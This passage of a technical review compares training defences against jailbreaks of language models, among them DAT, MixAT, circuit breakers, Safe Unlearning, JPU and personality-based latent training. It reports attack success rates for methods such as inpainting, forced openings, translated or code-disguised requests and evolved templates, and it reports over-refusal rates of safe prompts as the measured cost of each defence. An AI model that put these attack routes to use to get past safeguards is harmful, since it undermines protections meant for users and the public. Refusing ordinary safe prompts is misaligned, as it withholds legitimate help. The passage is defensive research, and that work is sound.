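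The success rate of inpainting against DAT is 32% in the main table and 22% in these ablations, although both models trained on 16 prompts per behaviour. Hu and colleagues do not explain the difference. The most likely reason is that the two models balance robustness and helpfulness differently. The ablation model answered only about 40% of XSTest's safe prompts, compared with 46% for the model in the main table, and a model that refuses more prompts overall will also refuse more attacks. The 32% figure is fairer to compare with other defences, because CAT and MixAT had almost the same XSTest score as the model in the main table.

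### Does DAT cover ordinary language?

DAT's advantage in the main table depends almost entirely on inpainting, which uses the same technique that generated DAT's training prompts. The test behaviours are mostly different from those in training, so the model had not simply memorised the test, but DAT was the only defence trained on 1,600 prompts written this way.

The table gives a rough estimate of the results without inpainting. The share of behaviours that at least one of the other four attacks breaks must be between the highest of their success rates and the sum of all four. On Llama 3, that range is 8% to 18% for DAT, 4% to 10% for MixAT, 13% to 17% for CAT and 15% to 25% for LAT, so MixAT would probably be slightly more robust than DAT without inpainting. On Qwen2.5, the ranges are 5% to 8% for DAT and 5% to 7% for MixAT, which is practically a tie.

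Hu and colleagues give two reasons to take inpainting seriously as a test. The prompts it found for Llama 3 also worked on five other models much more often than optimised suffixes or random variations did, and they were more varied in meaning than the prompts from those two attacks. This is good evidence that inpainting exposes a real weakness that many models share. It is weaker evidence that a model that resists inpainting would resist other natural rewrites.

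The obvious test would use the past-tense and translated rewrites that motivated the method, but the five attacks in the appendix of Hu and colleagues' paper include neither. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, partly filled this gap by training three models with DAT and attacking them with requests in several languages. They report the average harmfulness of the answers on a scale from 0 to 100, rather than a success rate.

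| Model | No defence | LAT | DAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.8 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.0 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.5 | 11.3 | 9.9 |

DAT was only slightly better than LAT, which does not specifically address wording. The difference was equally small on requests disguised as computer code. This casts some doubt on the claim that DAT closes the gap between training prompts and ordinary language. The small differences may be partly because Chen and colleagues used the same fine-tuning set-up for every method. The generated prompts may also have been mostly in English, in which case models trained with DAT would have learned little about other languages. DAT's performance on changes of tense is still unknown.

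More varied prompts also don't directly address what happens once a model has started to answer. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, took a Qwen2.5 model trained with DAT and forced its reply to begin with the first few tokens of a harmful answer. The model then refused or changed the subject much less often, and otherwise either complied or produced broken text. They argue that DAT's losses cover only one refusal and one harmful answer for each prompt, so two models could have the same training loss even if one always turns back after a harmful opening and the other never does. Their proof assumes that a model's predictions at different points in a text can vary independently, which isn't true of a real network, but their experiment suggests the problem occurs in practice.

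Their alternative has the model generate its own answer to an attacked prompt. Wherever the answer is harmful, training pushes each next-token prediction toward what the same model would have predicted after the undisguised request. The resulting models had a lower worst-case attack success rate than DAT on two base models and recovered better after a harmful opening, but over-refusal was still a problem.

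### MixAT and the choice of test

MixAT's own history suggests how much a defence's score can depend on the choice of attacks. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, also wanted training to cover more wordings, but they used an ordinary language model to rewrite harmful requests persuasively. MixAT then applies CAT's search to the rewritten prompt. If $\mathcal{R}(x)$ is the set of rewrites of a request $x$, the permitted alterations are

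$$\{\,x'+\delta \;:\; x'\in\mathcal{R}(x),\ \|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon\,\}.$$

CAT explores a small region around the original request, and MixAT explores a similar region around each rewrite. By default, half of MixAT's training batches use rewrites and half use the original requests. MixAT starts from the same requests as CAT, so it needs no new behaviours.

Dékány and colleagues tested it on 40 HarmBench behaviours with persuasive rewrites, two attacker models, optimised suffixes, and several other attacks. This table gives the share of behaviours for which at least one attack succeeded:

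| Training | Zephyr 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90% |
| CAT | 67.5% | 82.5% |
| Rewrites only | 77.5% | 70% |
| Rewrites and CAT on separate batches | 22.5% | 37.5% |
| MixAT | 15% | 25% |
| MixAT with some optimised suffixes | 7.5% | 15% |

Neither rewrites nor CAT gave much worst-case protection alone, but together they did. Zephyr's worst-case rate was 22.5% when only one batch in ten used rewrites, compared with 75% after the same length of training without any. These numbers are noisy, because each behaviour counts for 2.5 percentage points. When Dékány and colleagues repeated the attacks on a single CAT model three times, its worst-case rate ranged from 40% to 70%.

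Hu and colleagues tested the last version in the table, which uses optimised suffixes. Its developers had measured a worst-case rate of 15% on Llama 3, but Hu and colleagues measured 77%. The behaviours and the judge were different, but inpainting accounts for nearly all of the gap, since the other four attacks succeeded no more than 4% of the time. MixAT looked very robust until it was tested on a kind of prompt that its developers had not considered. DAT has had few such tests so far, so its 36% could be similarly optimistic.

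MixAT may fail against inpainting because it covers persuasion well, but persuasion is only one of many prompt styles. In tests by Dékány and colleagues, persuasive rewrites never succeeded against Llama 3 trained with MixAT. Hu and colleagues instead suggest that MixAT fails because it trains on prompts that exploit the quirks of one model. This is true of its optimised suffixes, but they were only a tenth of its training mix, and its persuasive rewrites are fluent English.

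When Dékány and colleagues created all of MixAT's adversarial examples before training, using the original model, the worst-case rate on Llama 3 roughly doubled, from 25% to more than 50%. DAT repeats its search for alterations at every update, but it generates its prompts only once, before training starts. Generating new prompts as the model improves might make DAT more robust, but it would take considerably more computation.

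DAT's preparation already takes a lot of compute, because LLaDA generates about 100,000 candidates for 100 behaviours, and the target model and the judge have to process all of them. The 1,600 that remain outnumber the roughly 1,200 prompts in the original CAT training set. DAT therefore reduces the number of harmful requests that people have to collect, but not the number of harmful prompts in training.

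### Rapid response

Generated prompts can also help after an attack has appeared. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block each whole class after seeing a few examples, instead of trying to make a model robust to everything in advance. At the time, attackers were breaking new defences within hours of their release.

Peng and colleagues call the central step proliferation. A language model reads one observed jailbreak, summarises its strategy, and writes similar prompts that ask for other kinds of harm. These prompts stay close to an attack that worked, whereas DAT's generator starts from a harmful answer and searches for any prompt that might lead to it.

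Peng and colleagues built a benchmark, RapidResponseBench, to test the idea. It includes six attack strategies, among them attacker models, conversations that gradually become harmful, and requests written in cipher. The defender sees a small number of successful attacks from each strategy. The benchmark then measures how often new attacks of the same kind succeed, and how often modified versions that the defender has not seen do. The training and test attacks ask for different harmful behaviours. The benchmark also measures how often the system refuses harmless questions that people had asked ChatGPT. Peng and colleagues tested three language models, including GPT-4o, each with a separate filter that reads incoming prompts.

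They compared five ways of using the observed and generated jailbreaks:

- fine-tuning the filter on them, together with an equal number of harmless prompts;
- having a language model write text-matching rules that catch them;
- training a simple classifier on numerical representations of the prompts;
- showing the filter the five known jailbreaks most similar to each new prompt;
- adding a short reminder to the user's prompt, chosen to neutralise similar attacks.

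Fine-tuning the filter worked best. With one observed example of each strategy, it reduced the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 240, and that of modified versions by a factor of more than 15. Text-matching rules reduced the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 15, but they were much less effective against modified versions, as one would expect from rules that match particular strings. The fine-tuned filter refused hardly any additional harmless questions, although Peng and colleagues note that it had trained on questions from the same collection.

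In their most informative experiment, Peng and colleagues varied the number of generated jailbreaks. Without any, the fine-tuned filter let through 12% of attacks, averaged over the similar and modified ones. With 1,000 attempts per strategy, it let through about 1.3%. They kept the training set the same size by repeating the observed examples when they had fewer generated ones, so the improvement came from the variety of the examples rather than from longer training. Using a more capable generator helped less consistently. The strongest reduced the attack success rate by about 40% compared with the weakest, but in between, a more capable generator sometimes did worse than a less capable one.

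As with DAT, people have to find fewer prompts themselves. The generator wrote about 1,000 attack prompts for each strategy from a single observed jailbreak, producing a training set of 5,000 to 6,000. Some were poor copies that no longer contained a harmful request, but the filter still learned from the rest.

A filter has an easier task than a chat model because it only sorts prompts into two groups, and further training can't make it worse at writing or reasoning. So the large reductions are not evidence that a chat model could learn to refuse a new kind of attack from so little data. The modified attacks in the benchmark were fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker could study the updated filter and look for a way around it, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge. The approach also depends on someone noticing the first successful attack. This may be acceptable if an attacker needs many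 exchanges to do serious damage, but not if a single answer is enough.

### Variety in the model's activations

Chen and colleagues think that DAT varies the wrong thing. Its prompts differ, but CAT's search pulls each of them toward one fixed harmful answer. ReFAT has a similar limitation, because it always removes the same direction from the activations. Real jailbreaks produce many kinds of harmful reply, such as a scene in a role-play, a piece of code or an answer in another language. Chen and colleagues therefore left the training prompts plain and varied the changes they made inside the model.

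Their method, Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment, learns 64 directions at the same time. It adds one direction, $v_k$, to the activations at an early layer and measures how much the activations change at a later layer, where the model is closer to deciding how to respond. Averaging this change over a small batch of harmful prompts gives a vector $c_k$. The search then chooses the directions that maximise

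$$\|C\|_{*},\qquad C=[c_1,\dots,c_K],$$

where $\|C\|_*$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values.

This quantity grows when the changes are large, when a direction has the same effect on different prompts (inconsistent effects cancel in the average), and when different directions have different effects. For example, if $c_1$ and $c_2$ both have length 1, the nuclear norm is $\sqrt{2}\approx1.41$ when they are identical and 2 when they are at right angles.

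This objective rewards strong and varied departures from the model's usual reaction to harmful prompts, which is to refuse. It doesn't measure whether the replies are harmful. Even so, in a ten-step search on one model, the share of harmful replies rose from 17% to 67%, and the harmful replies became more varied in meaning. The model then learns to refuse harmful prompts under all 64 alterations and to answer harmless prompts as the original model would.

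Training used 1,000 harmful prompts, 1,000 ordinary ones and 1,000 safe prompts that sound alarming. Each harmful prompt needs a refusal but no harmful answer, so this method requires less preparation than CAT, LAT or DAT. The table shows how harmful each model's answers were, on the same scale from 0 to 100, averaged here over all seven attacks. It also shows the share of safe but alarming-sounding prompts from OR-Bench that each model refused.

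| Model and defence | Average harmfulness | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, no defence | 29.4 | 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, DAT | 8.7 | 15.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, target-free | 4.1 | 12.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, no defence | 15.7 | 10.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, DAT | 6.3 | 27.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, target-free | 4.2 | 19.5% |
| Mistral 7B, no defence | 50.8 | 1.2% |
| Mistral 7B, DAT | 10.9 | 3.3% |
| Mistral 7B, target-free | 5.3 | 4.2% |

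The new method did better than DAT on all three models, but on Llama 3 almost three quarters of its advantage came from a single attack, which disguises requests as code. The score for that attack was 8.3, against 19.0 for DAT. Chen and colleagues found that some of the learned directions made models reply in code, which may explain why training against them helped so much. On requests in several languages, the advantage on Llama 3 was small (3.5 against 4.1). The over-refusal figures may make the method look better than it is, because its 1,000 alarming but safe training prompts came from OR-Bench, as did the test prompts, though from a different part.

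To test whether variety was responsible, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 with no alterations, with one direction aimed at a fixed harmful answer, with 512 learned directions, and with the 64 most dissimilar of those 512. The last two versions were about equally robust, and clearly more so than the first two. Chen and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than the number of directions. The experiment shows that 64 varied directions are enough to roughly match 512, but it did not include 64 similar or randomly chosen ones, which might have worked just as well. All four versions also used the same harmful prompts, so it is unclear whether more varied alterations would let a developer train on fewer than 1,000 prompts.

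## The view that training should target harmful answers

The methods described so far prepare a model for the many ways attackers might disguise a request. Another approach targets the harmful answer instead. Someone who wants to steal a neighbour's bike can ask in the past tense, in French or with a gibberish suffix, but a useful answer contains much the same steps each time. A model that cannot produce those steps is safe whichever prompt asks for them. Suppressing a limited range of answers should take fewer examples than learning to recognise an unlimited range of prompts. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) write in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* that developers only have to "ensure coverage of a well defined set of such outputs".

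Adversarial training already uses harmful answers in the away loss. On this view, training can leave out the search for altered prompts if it suppresses harmful answers thoroughly enough.

### Circuit breakers and RMU

Circuit breakers work on a model's activations rather than on its words. Let $z$ be a text that contains a harmful answer, $\mathbf{h}_{\theta_0}(z)$ the original model's activations while it processes that text, and $\mathbf{h}_\theta(z)$ those of the model in training. The main loss is

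$$L_{\text{reroute}}=\max\big(0,\ \cos(\mathbf{h}_{\theta_0}(z),\,\mathbf{h}_\theta(z))\big).$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training therefore turns the activations until they share nothing with the direction that used to lead to the harmful answer. A model in this state often breaks off into incoherent text. On harmless text $x$, a retain loss keeps the activations where they were:

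$$L_{\text{retain}}=\|\mathbf{h}_{\theta_0}(x)-\mathbf{h}_\theta(x)\|_2.$$

Training starts with all the weight on rerouting and ends with equal weight on both losses.

The idea grew out of an older method, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), whose purpose was to remove hazardous knowledge such as that needed for biological weapons. RMU pushes the activations toward a fixed random vector $\mathbf{u}$, scaled up by a large constant $c$:

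$$L_{\text{RMU}}=\|\mathbf{h}_\theta(z)-c\,\mathbf{u}\|_2.$$

Zou and colleagues found that $c$ needed a lot of tuning, and training did not converge when they used a version of this loss in their comparison.

Zou and colleagues used an uncensored model to write their harmful examples, both the requests and the answers. Llama 3 tends to refuse such requests, so it does not enter the states that training is meant to redirect. The researchers therefore deleted the requests from some examples and kept only the harmful answers. Training took 150 updates with 16 examples each, so it used at most 2,400 harmful examples, none of them made with the attacks used in testing. It ran for 20 minutes on one processor.

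These are some of the attack success rates on HarmBench. In a forced opening, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply.

| Attack | Mistral | R2D2 | Mistral with circuit breakers | Llama 3 | Llama 3 with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Optimised suffixes | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
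| Translation | 34.1% | 4.7% | 7.3% | 19.3% | 3.5% |
| Forced opening | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Average of ten attacks | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

The row for forced openings is the most informative because these attacks skip the point at which a model decides whether to refuse. A defence that only recognises bad prompts can do little against them. R2D2, which trained against optimised suffixes, did better than circuit breakers on such suffixes and on translated requests. On 500 ordinary requests that people had sent to GPT-4, circuit breakers raised Llama 3's refusal rate from 2.2% to 6.2%.

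To test how much suppressing one kind of harmful answer helps with another, Zou and colleagues divided their training data into six categories of harm and trained a separate model on each. Every model was robust in its own category. In other categories, robustness depended largely on how similar they were to the training category, and training on a broad category such as illegal activities carried over better than training on a narrow one such as cybercrime. Training therefore still needs a reasonably complete set of harmful answers, even if it doesn't need a complete set of prompts.

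Circuit breakers have done worse in later tests. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) reports that a stronger white-box attack succeeded every time against both published models. Circuit breakers also did badly against inpainting in Hu and colleagues' comparison.

### How Safe Unlearning works

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Unlearning*, pursued the same idea with ordinary losses on text. Their method adds up three of them:

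$$L = L_{\text{help}} + a\,L_{\text{refuse}} + b\,L_{\text{forget}}.$$

$L_{\text{help}}$ rewards good answers to harmless prompts and $L_{\text{refuse}}$ rewards refusals of harmful ones, while $a$ and $b$ set the balance. The third loss makes a harmful answer $\hat{y}$ less probable than it was under the original model:

$$L_{\text{forget}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta\,\log\frac{f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x)}{f_{\theta_0}(\hat{y}\mid x)}\right),$$

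where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ and $\beta$ is a positive constant. This loss comes from a method called Negative Preference Optimization (NPO).

The simpler choice would be gradient ascent, which pushes $\log f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x)$ down with constant force. It does not tell the model where the lost probability should go, and in practice it wrecked the models, which answered jailbreaks with one repeated syllable. Jain and colleagues had met the same problem in 2023. In $L_{\text{forget}}$, the force is instead proportional to

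$$w=\beta\,\frac{f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x)^{\beta}}{f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x)^{\beta}+f_{\theta_0}(\hat{y}\mid x)^{\beta}}.$$

With $\beta=1$, $w$ starts at one half. When the harmful answer is 100 times less probable than at the start, $w$ is about 0.01, so the push is about 50 times weaker. The refusals give the model something to write instead.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way of training chat models on pairs of better and worse answers, can have nearly the same effect. For a refusal $y$ and a harmful answer $\hat{y}$, its loss is

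$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(\beta m).$$

The margin $m$ is the quantity that CAPO calls $h$, without the alteration to the prompt. DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the refusal's gain and the harmful answer's, so the model can reduce it by making the harmful answer extremely improbable. How far this goes depends on $\beta$, because the push is proportional to $\sigma(-\beta m)$. At a margin of 10, the push has dropped to about a ten-thousandth of its starting strength if $\beta=1$, but only to about half if $\beta=0.1$. With a small $\beta$, DPO keeps pushing the harmful answer down long after refusal has become more likely, and in effect becomes an unlearning method.

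Safe Unlearning closely resembles continuous adversarial training without the adversary, so its success is puzzling, because Xhonneux and colleagues had gained no robustness when they left out the adversary's alterations. A likely reason for the difference is that their losses soon stop reducing the probability of harmful answers, whereas Safe Unlearning drives it much lower.

### From 100 questions to 20

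In the 2024 version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues trained on 100 harmful questions from AdvBench and 500 harmless ones, with no jailbreak prompts. An uncensored model wrote 20 harmful answers to each harmful question, and they kept the five least alike. For testing, they combined 20 jailbreak prompts with questions from other collections. The table shows the results for Vicuna on 100 of those questions. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. A value of 3 means that the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among three equally likely tokens.

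| Training | Perplexity of harmful answers | Jailbreak success | Questions that at least one prompt broke | Over-refusal on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | 82.6% | 100% | 8.0% |
| Refusal training | 3.8 | 68.6% | 100% | 30.0% |
| DPO | 1,300 | 11.9% | 87% | 37.2% |
| Gradient ascent with a threshold | 860 million | 6.1% | 55% | 32.8% |
| Safe Unlearning | 110,000 | 4.4% | 45% | 24.0% |

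Refusal training taught Vicuna to refuse almost every new harmful question when asked directly, but it left harmful answers as probable as before, and jailbreaks still elicited them. The three methods that made those answers improbable cut jailbreak success to 12% or less. Beyond a certain point, making the answers even less probable, as measured by higher perplexity, did not reduce jailbreak success further.

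Zhang and colleagues also cut the number of harmful questions from 100 to 20, and jailbreak success on the new questions rose only from 4.4% to 7.7%. This comes closer to testing how many behaviours robustness requires than anything in the work on CAT, LAT or ReFAT. Llama 2's developers used about 100,000 safety examples, and the same jailbreaks succeeded against the model 38.0% of the time, or 21.9% with a safety prompt added. However, Zhang and colleagues' 20 questions came with 100 harmful answers, and having several answers to each question made a clear difference when there were so few questions. Variety in the answers therefore partly made up for having fewer questions.

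The results are worse in the column for questions that at least one prompt broke. An attacker who tried all 20 jailbreaks and also asked directly would have got an unsafe answer to 45% of the questions from Vicuna and 70% from Mistral. Zhang and colleagues point out that many of these answers only agree to help and give no harmful steps, so the true figures may be considerably lower. They did not recount the answers under a stricter rule.

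### The HarmBench experiment

In the revised version of May 2025, Zhang and colleagues trained on 100 HarmBench behaviours and 1,000 harmless dialogues, again without jailbreak prompts, and tested on 100 other HarmBench behaviours. They compared Safe Unlearning with refusal training, DPO, RMU and circuit breakers on the same data.

On Llama 3.1, an attack that automatically evolves jailbreak templates succeeded 78% of the time after refusal training and 1% after Safe Unlearning. For templates that people had written, the success rate fell from 54.3% to 0.8%. Two further attacks gave these results:

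| | Mutated templates | Disguised requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, original | 39% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1, refusal training | 48% | 81% |
| Llama 3.1, Safe Unlearning | 1% | 7% |
| Mistral, original | 84% | 76% |
| Mistral, refusal training | 22% | 73% |
| Mistral, Safe Unlearning | 1% | 14% |

The pattern held on Qwen2.5 models with 3, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Forced openings succeeded 75% to 90% of the time against the original models, 76% to 91% after refusal training, and never after Safe Unlearning. Scores for conversation and general knowledge hardly changed. But when Zhang and colleagues left out the loss on the harmless dialogues, Llama 3.1's conversation score dropped from 6.78 to 3.23 out of 10.

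A hundred behaviours is about a twelfth of what CAT uses and a fiftieth of what ReFAT uses. The choice of behaviours can't explain the difference in results between this method and refusal training, since both used the same ones.

Prompts from attacker models still succeeded some of the time, as did open-ended requests, perhaps because a speech or a story has no standard list of steps that training could have suppressed. The "unseen" behaviours also came from the same benchmark as the training ones, so they shared its style and categories of harm. The 2024 experiment is stronger on this point because it used different collections for training and testing.

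Safe Unlearning also refused as many as 29.6% of XSTest's safe prompts, compared with 4.0% for the undefended model. DPO with a small $\beta$ refused 35.6%. On the model where Safe Unlearning refused 29.6%, circuit breakers refused only 5.2%. Training on XSTest prompts can't explain this difference, because the methods shared their training data, though it might explain the difference in Hu and colleagues' comparison. The gap may arise partly because circuit breakers don't train the model to refuse anything. When a safe prompt triggers them, the model tends to produce garbled text, which a judge looking for refusals could miss. Zou and colleagues allowed for this in their own test by counting improbable text as a refusal.

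### The ripple effect

Unlearning one set of harmful answers can protect a model against requests for others. For example, a model that unlearns the steps of a theft may also become unable to explain how to make a bomb. Zhang and colleagues call this the ripple effect. They attribute it to similarities among harmful answers and offer two kinds of evidence.

One explanation is that harmful answers share steps and phrases. After unlearning, Vicuna gave very low probabilities to nearly all the specific steps in an answer about sneaking into a cinema, including steps that had not appeared in training. It also became less likely to use a stock opening when answering one harmful question, where the probability of a word in the phrase "Here are a few ways" fell from 0.42 to almost zero. In an answer about unusual Christmas traditions, the probability for a similar phrase only fell from 0.95 to 0.93,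 so the model had learned to avoid such phrases in harmful contexts, not in general.

Harmful answers also lie close together in the model's activations, apart from harmless ones, even when the model sees the answers without the questions. Jailbreak prompts, by contrast, form separate clusters far from plain harmful requests. This is consistent with the failure of refusal training. But the harmless answers in the comparison were replies to harmless questions, so the two groups of answers differ in subject as well as harmfulness, and the clusters alone can't show whether the model represents subject or harmfulness.

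Later work supplies better evidence. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the individual weights that a model needs in order to write harmful answers. They scored each weight $W$ by

$$I(W)=\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\,W\cdot\nabla_W L(z)\,\big],$$

where $L(z)$ is low when the model finds the harmful answer in $z$ probable. A strongly negative score means that setting $W$ to zero would make the answer less probable. They set the weights with the most negative scores to zero, sparing any that also matter for ordinary tasks.

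Orgad and colleagues sharply reduced harmful answers under several jailbreaks by removing 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion. When they chose the weights using only requests for malware, the model also produced far less hate speech and fewer instructions for physical harm. In a control experiment, factual knowledge was harder to remove without affecting other abilities. Harmful answers were much easier to separate from other abilities in models that had been through safety training than in the models they started from, so earlier refusal training may partly explain why unlearning is easy.

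If such a small shared mechanism exists, 100 behaviours, or 20, could plausibly be enough to find and weaken it. This is an inference, because Orgad and colleagues did not examine models trained with Safe Unlearning. Their results also fit poorly with those of Zou and colleagues, who found that training on a narrow category such as cybercrime carried over less well. The mechanism may be partly common to all harms and partly specific to each.

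Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, likewise traced harmful answers to a sparse set of neurons, which they found in the last layer.

### Forgetting or suppressing?

Models probably retain harmful knowledge after "unlearning". The models that Orgad and colleagues pruned could still recognise a harmful request and explain its dangers, and fine-tuning on a few harmful examples largely restored their harmful answers. The pruned models also refused more harmless questions, such as those about financial advice. Orgad and colleagues think that the mechanism is tied to the subjects a model has learned to refuse, so pruning also affects answers to harmless questions on nearby subjects. This may partly explain Safe Unlearning's over-refusal.

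*RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods for unlearning dangerous biology, including RMU and circuit breakers, by giving Llama 3 models multiple-choice questions after unlearning. All eight methods lowered accuracy on harmless topics related to the target, with smaller losses on more distant topics. On the dangerous topics themselves, accuracy fell far less for differently worded questions than for the original test questions. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that current methods suppress particular phrasings rather than the underlying concepts.

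That seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, who found that unlearning spread easily to new behaviours, but the two groups measured different things. One tested whether the model could pick the right fact from a list, which requires knowledge. Zhang and colleagues tested whether it would write out a harmful answer, which it must do for a jailbreak to succeed. Unlearning seems to teach a habit of not writing harmful answers that spreads well to new behaviours, while the loss of facts spreads poorly. The habit may be enough to resist jailbreaks, unless the attacker can retrain the model.

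In *SafeLLM*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) aim for a more permanent change. Their method finds the token that contributes most to a harmful answer, locates the layer most responsible for it, and edits that layer's weights while limiting the effect on harmless text. They call the result irreversible forgetting, but since fine-tuning easily undid the pruning, this claim needs to be tested by retraining the edited model.

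### Replications and failures

Other groups have had much less success with unlearning. *JPU* (Wang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) compared methods including Safe Unlearning and circuit breakers on a mixture of six kinds of jailbreak.

| | Llama 2: jailbreak success | Llama 2: over-refusal | Llama 3: jailbreak success | Llama 3: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.2% | 28.8% | 16.4% | 3.2% |
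| Safe Unlearning | 13.5% | 27.8% | 15.7% | 5.4% |
| Circuit breakers | 11.2% | 29.8% | 14.8% | 5.6% |
| JPU | 4.4% | 22.4% | 12.2% | 1.6% |

Safe Unlearning made almost no difference to Llama 3's robustness. It also caused little over-refusal, far below the 29.6% that Zhang and colleagues measured on their model. Perhaps the training was gentler in this comparison, which would explain both results. Researchers promoting a rival method also have less incentive to get the best results from the methods they compare it with.

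Still, Wang and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't depend on tuning. They examined a model after a different unlearning method and found that successful jailbreaks relied on middle-layer parameters that unlearning had barely changed. Toward the last layers, the jailbreaks converged on the same pathways as plain harmful requests. So harmful answers share a mechanism, as Orgad and colleagues found, but training on plain requests may leave other routes to it open.

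Their own method, Jailbreak Path Unlearning (JPU), looks for those routes. It keeps a pool of jailbreaks, selects the ones that currently work, varies them, and retrains the parameters through which they act. The pool starts from only 50 harmful requests, combined with 200 jailbreak templates and strategies. The mixed test in the table uses the same requests, so some of JPU's advantage could come from training on them. In a separate comparison on Llama 2, updating the pool during training worked better than using a fixed pool, however varied. JPU therefore brings back the inner search of adversarial training, which targeting harmful answers was supposed to make unnecessary.

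Using more harmful examples does not solve the problem either. In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) applied plain unlearning to 40,000 harmful examples, 400 times as many questions as Zhang and colleagues had used. Their test closely resembled Zhang and colleagues' 2024 test, with 20 jailbreak prompts, questions from the same two collections and the same judge. On four small models, direct harmful questions never succeeded, but jailbreaks succeeded 21% to 42% of the time.

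Two differences make this less damaging than it looks. Sasaki and colleagues were preparing models for medical use, and the medical training alone made them easier to jailbreak, raising the success rate on one Llama model from 18.1% to 60.3%. Unlearning brought it back down to 25.5%. Their plain version also had no refusals to learn from, though Zhang and colleagues consider them essential. On the largest model, however, unlearning barely lowered the success rate (42.1%, against 45.9% with medical training alone).

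NPO, the main loss in Safe Unlearning, has also proved unreliable. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) tried it as a baseline but dropped it because it did not work well even after much tuning. In *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025), a model that had unlearned dangerous biology with NPO still gave harmful answers under jailbreaks. Neither paper directly tests Safe Unlearning, which combines NPO with refusals and harmless dialogues. A replication would have to train on the same 100 behaviours, match the over-refusal rate across methods, and use attacks that adapt to each trained model.

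## The view that harmful prompts can be left out

Safe Unlearning used 100 harmful questions, and did fairly well with 20. Some researchers think that training could work without any. A chat model has already been trained on a lot of text about crime and has usually learned to refuse some requests, so strengthening its general tendency to behave well may be enough.

The most developed method of this kind is Latent Personality Alignment (LPA), which applies LAT to statements from personality tests. Le, Williams-King and colleagues introduced it in *Latent Personality Alignment* in May 2026. In July, Merzouk and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the first paper, published a longer study with a revised version of the method.

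The idea of fixing a failure without examples of it is older. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, first trained a Llama 2 model on both desirable and undesirable texts, then continued with LAT on 10,000 desirable ones alone. This stage needed no undesirable examples because LAT searched only for changes that made the desirable text less probable. On one of two datasets, LAT suppressed undesirable text with less loss of performance than altering the token vectors did, but on the other it made no clear difference. Casper and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, but Sheshadri and colleagues later found that this untargeted form of LAT matched their targeted one against some jailbreaks and did much worse against others.

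### How LPA works

The statements come from the International Personality Item Pool, a public collection of questionnaire items. Merzouk and colleagues chose items for the traits of conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability. Their main version uses 66 statements that describe the undesirable end of a trait, such as "I shirk my duties". The required answer is always "I do not agree with this statement."

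For example, a prompt can consist of instructions for a personality self-assessment followed by the statement "I insult people." LAT's usual search looks for the change to the model's activations that most favours the answer "I agree with this statement." Suppose the model's probability of disagreeing is normally 0.95, and the search finds a change that lowers it to 0.3 (both figures are invented). Training then adjusts the weights so that the model disagrees even with that change in place.

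One training step consists of 16 rounds of search and four weight updates. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, took 30 steps, or 120 updates, and a run finishes within minutes on a single processor. LPA has no retain set, so Merzouk and colleagues kept the model useful by stopping training when its scores on ordinary tests began to fall.

None of the statements is a request for help, and none mentions weapons, fraud or hacking. But some are about harming people by insulting them or taking advantage of them.

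### The personality hypothesis

Merzouk and colleagues hypothesise that a model's representations of personality share structure with whatever makes it avoid harm, so training it to deny that it insults people could also make it refuse to explain how to build a bomb. If so, making the personality representations stable against attack would also protect harm avoidance. The argument for unlearning is similar, since harmful answers seem to share a mechanism, but this one requires a link between personality and harm avoidance, which look much less alike than two harmful answers do.

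Other researchers have linked models' personality to their safety. *The Better Angels of Machine Personality* (2024) reported that models' results on a personality questionnaire were closely related to toxicity, privacy and fairness, and that editing their personality traits could improve safety. Fitz and Romero (2025), in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, found that making models less conscientious lowered their scores on several safety tests. It also lowered their general knowledge scores, so some of the drop in safety scores may reflect a less capable model.

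Experiments that change models' activations provide more direct evidence. *Intrinsic Guardrails* (Aneja, Mittal and colleagues) studied models that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on narrow data. Removing directions associated with traits such as "evil" raised the rate of misaligned answers above 40%, and amplifying them lowered it below 3%.

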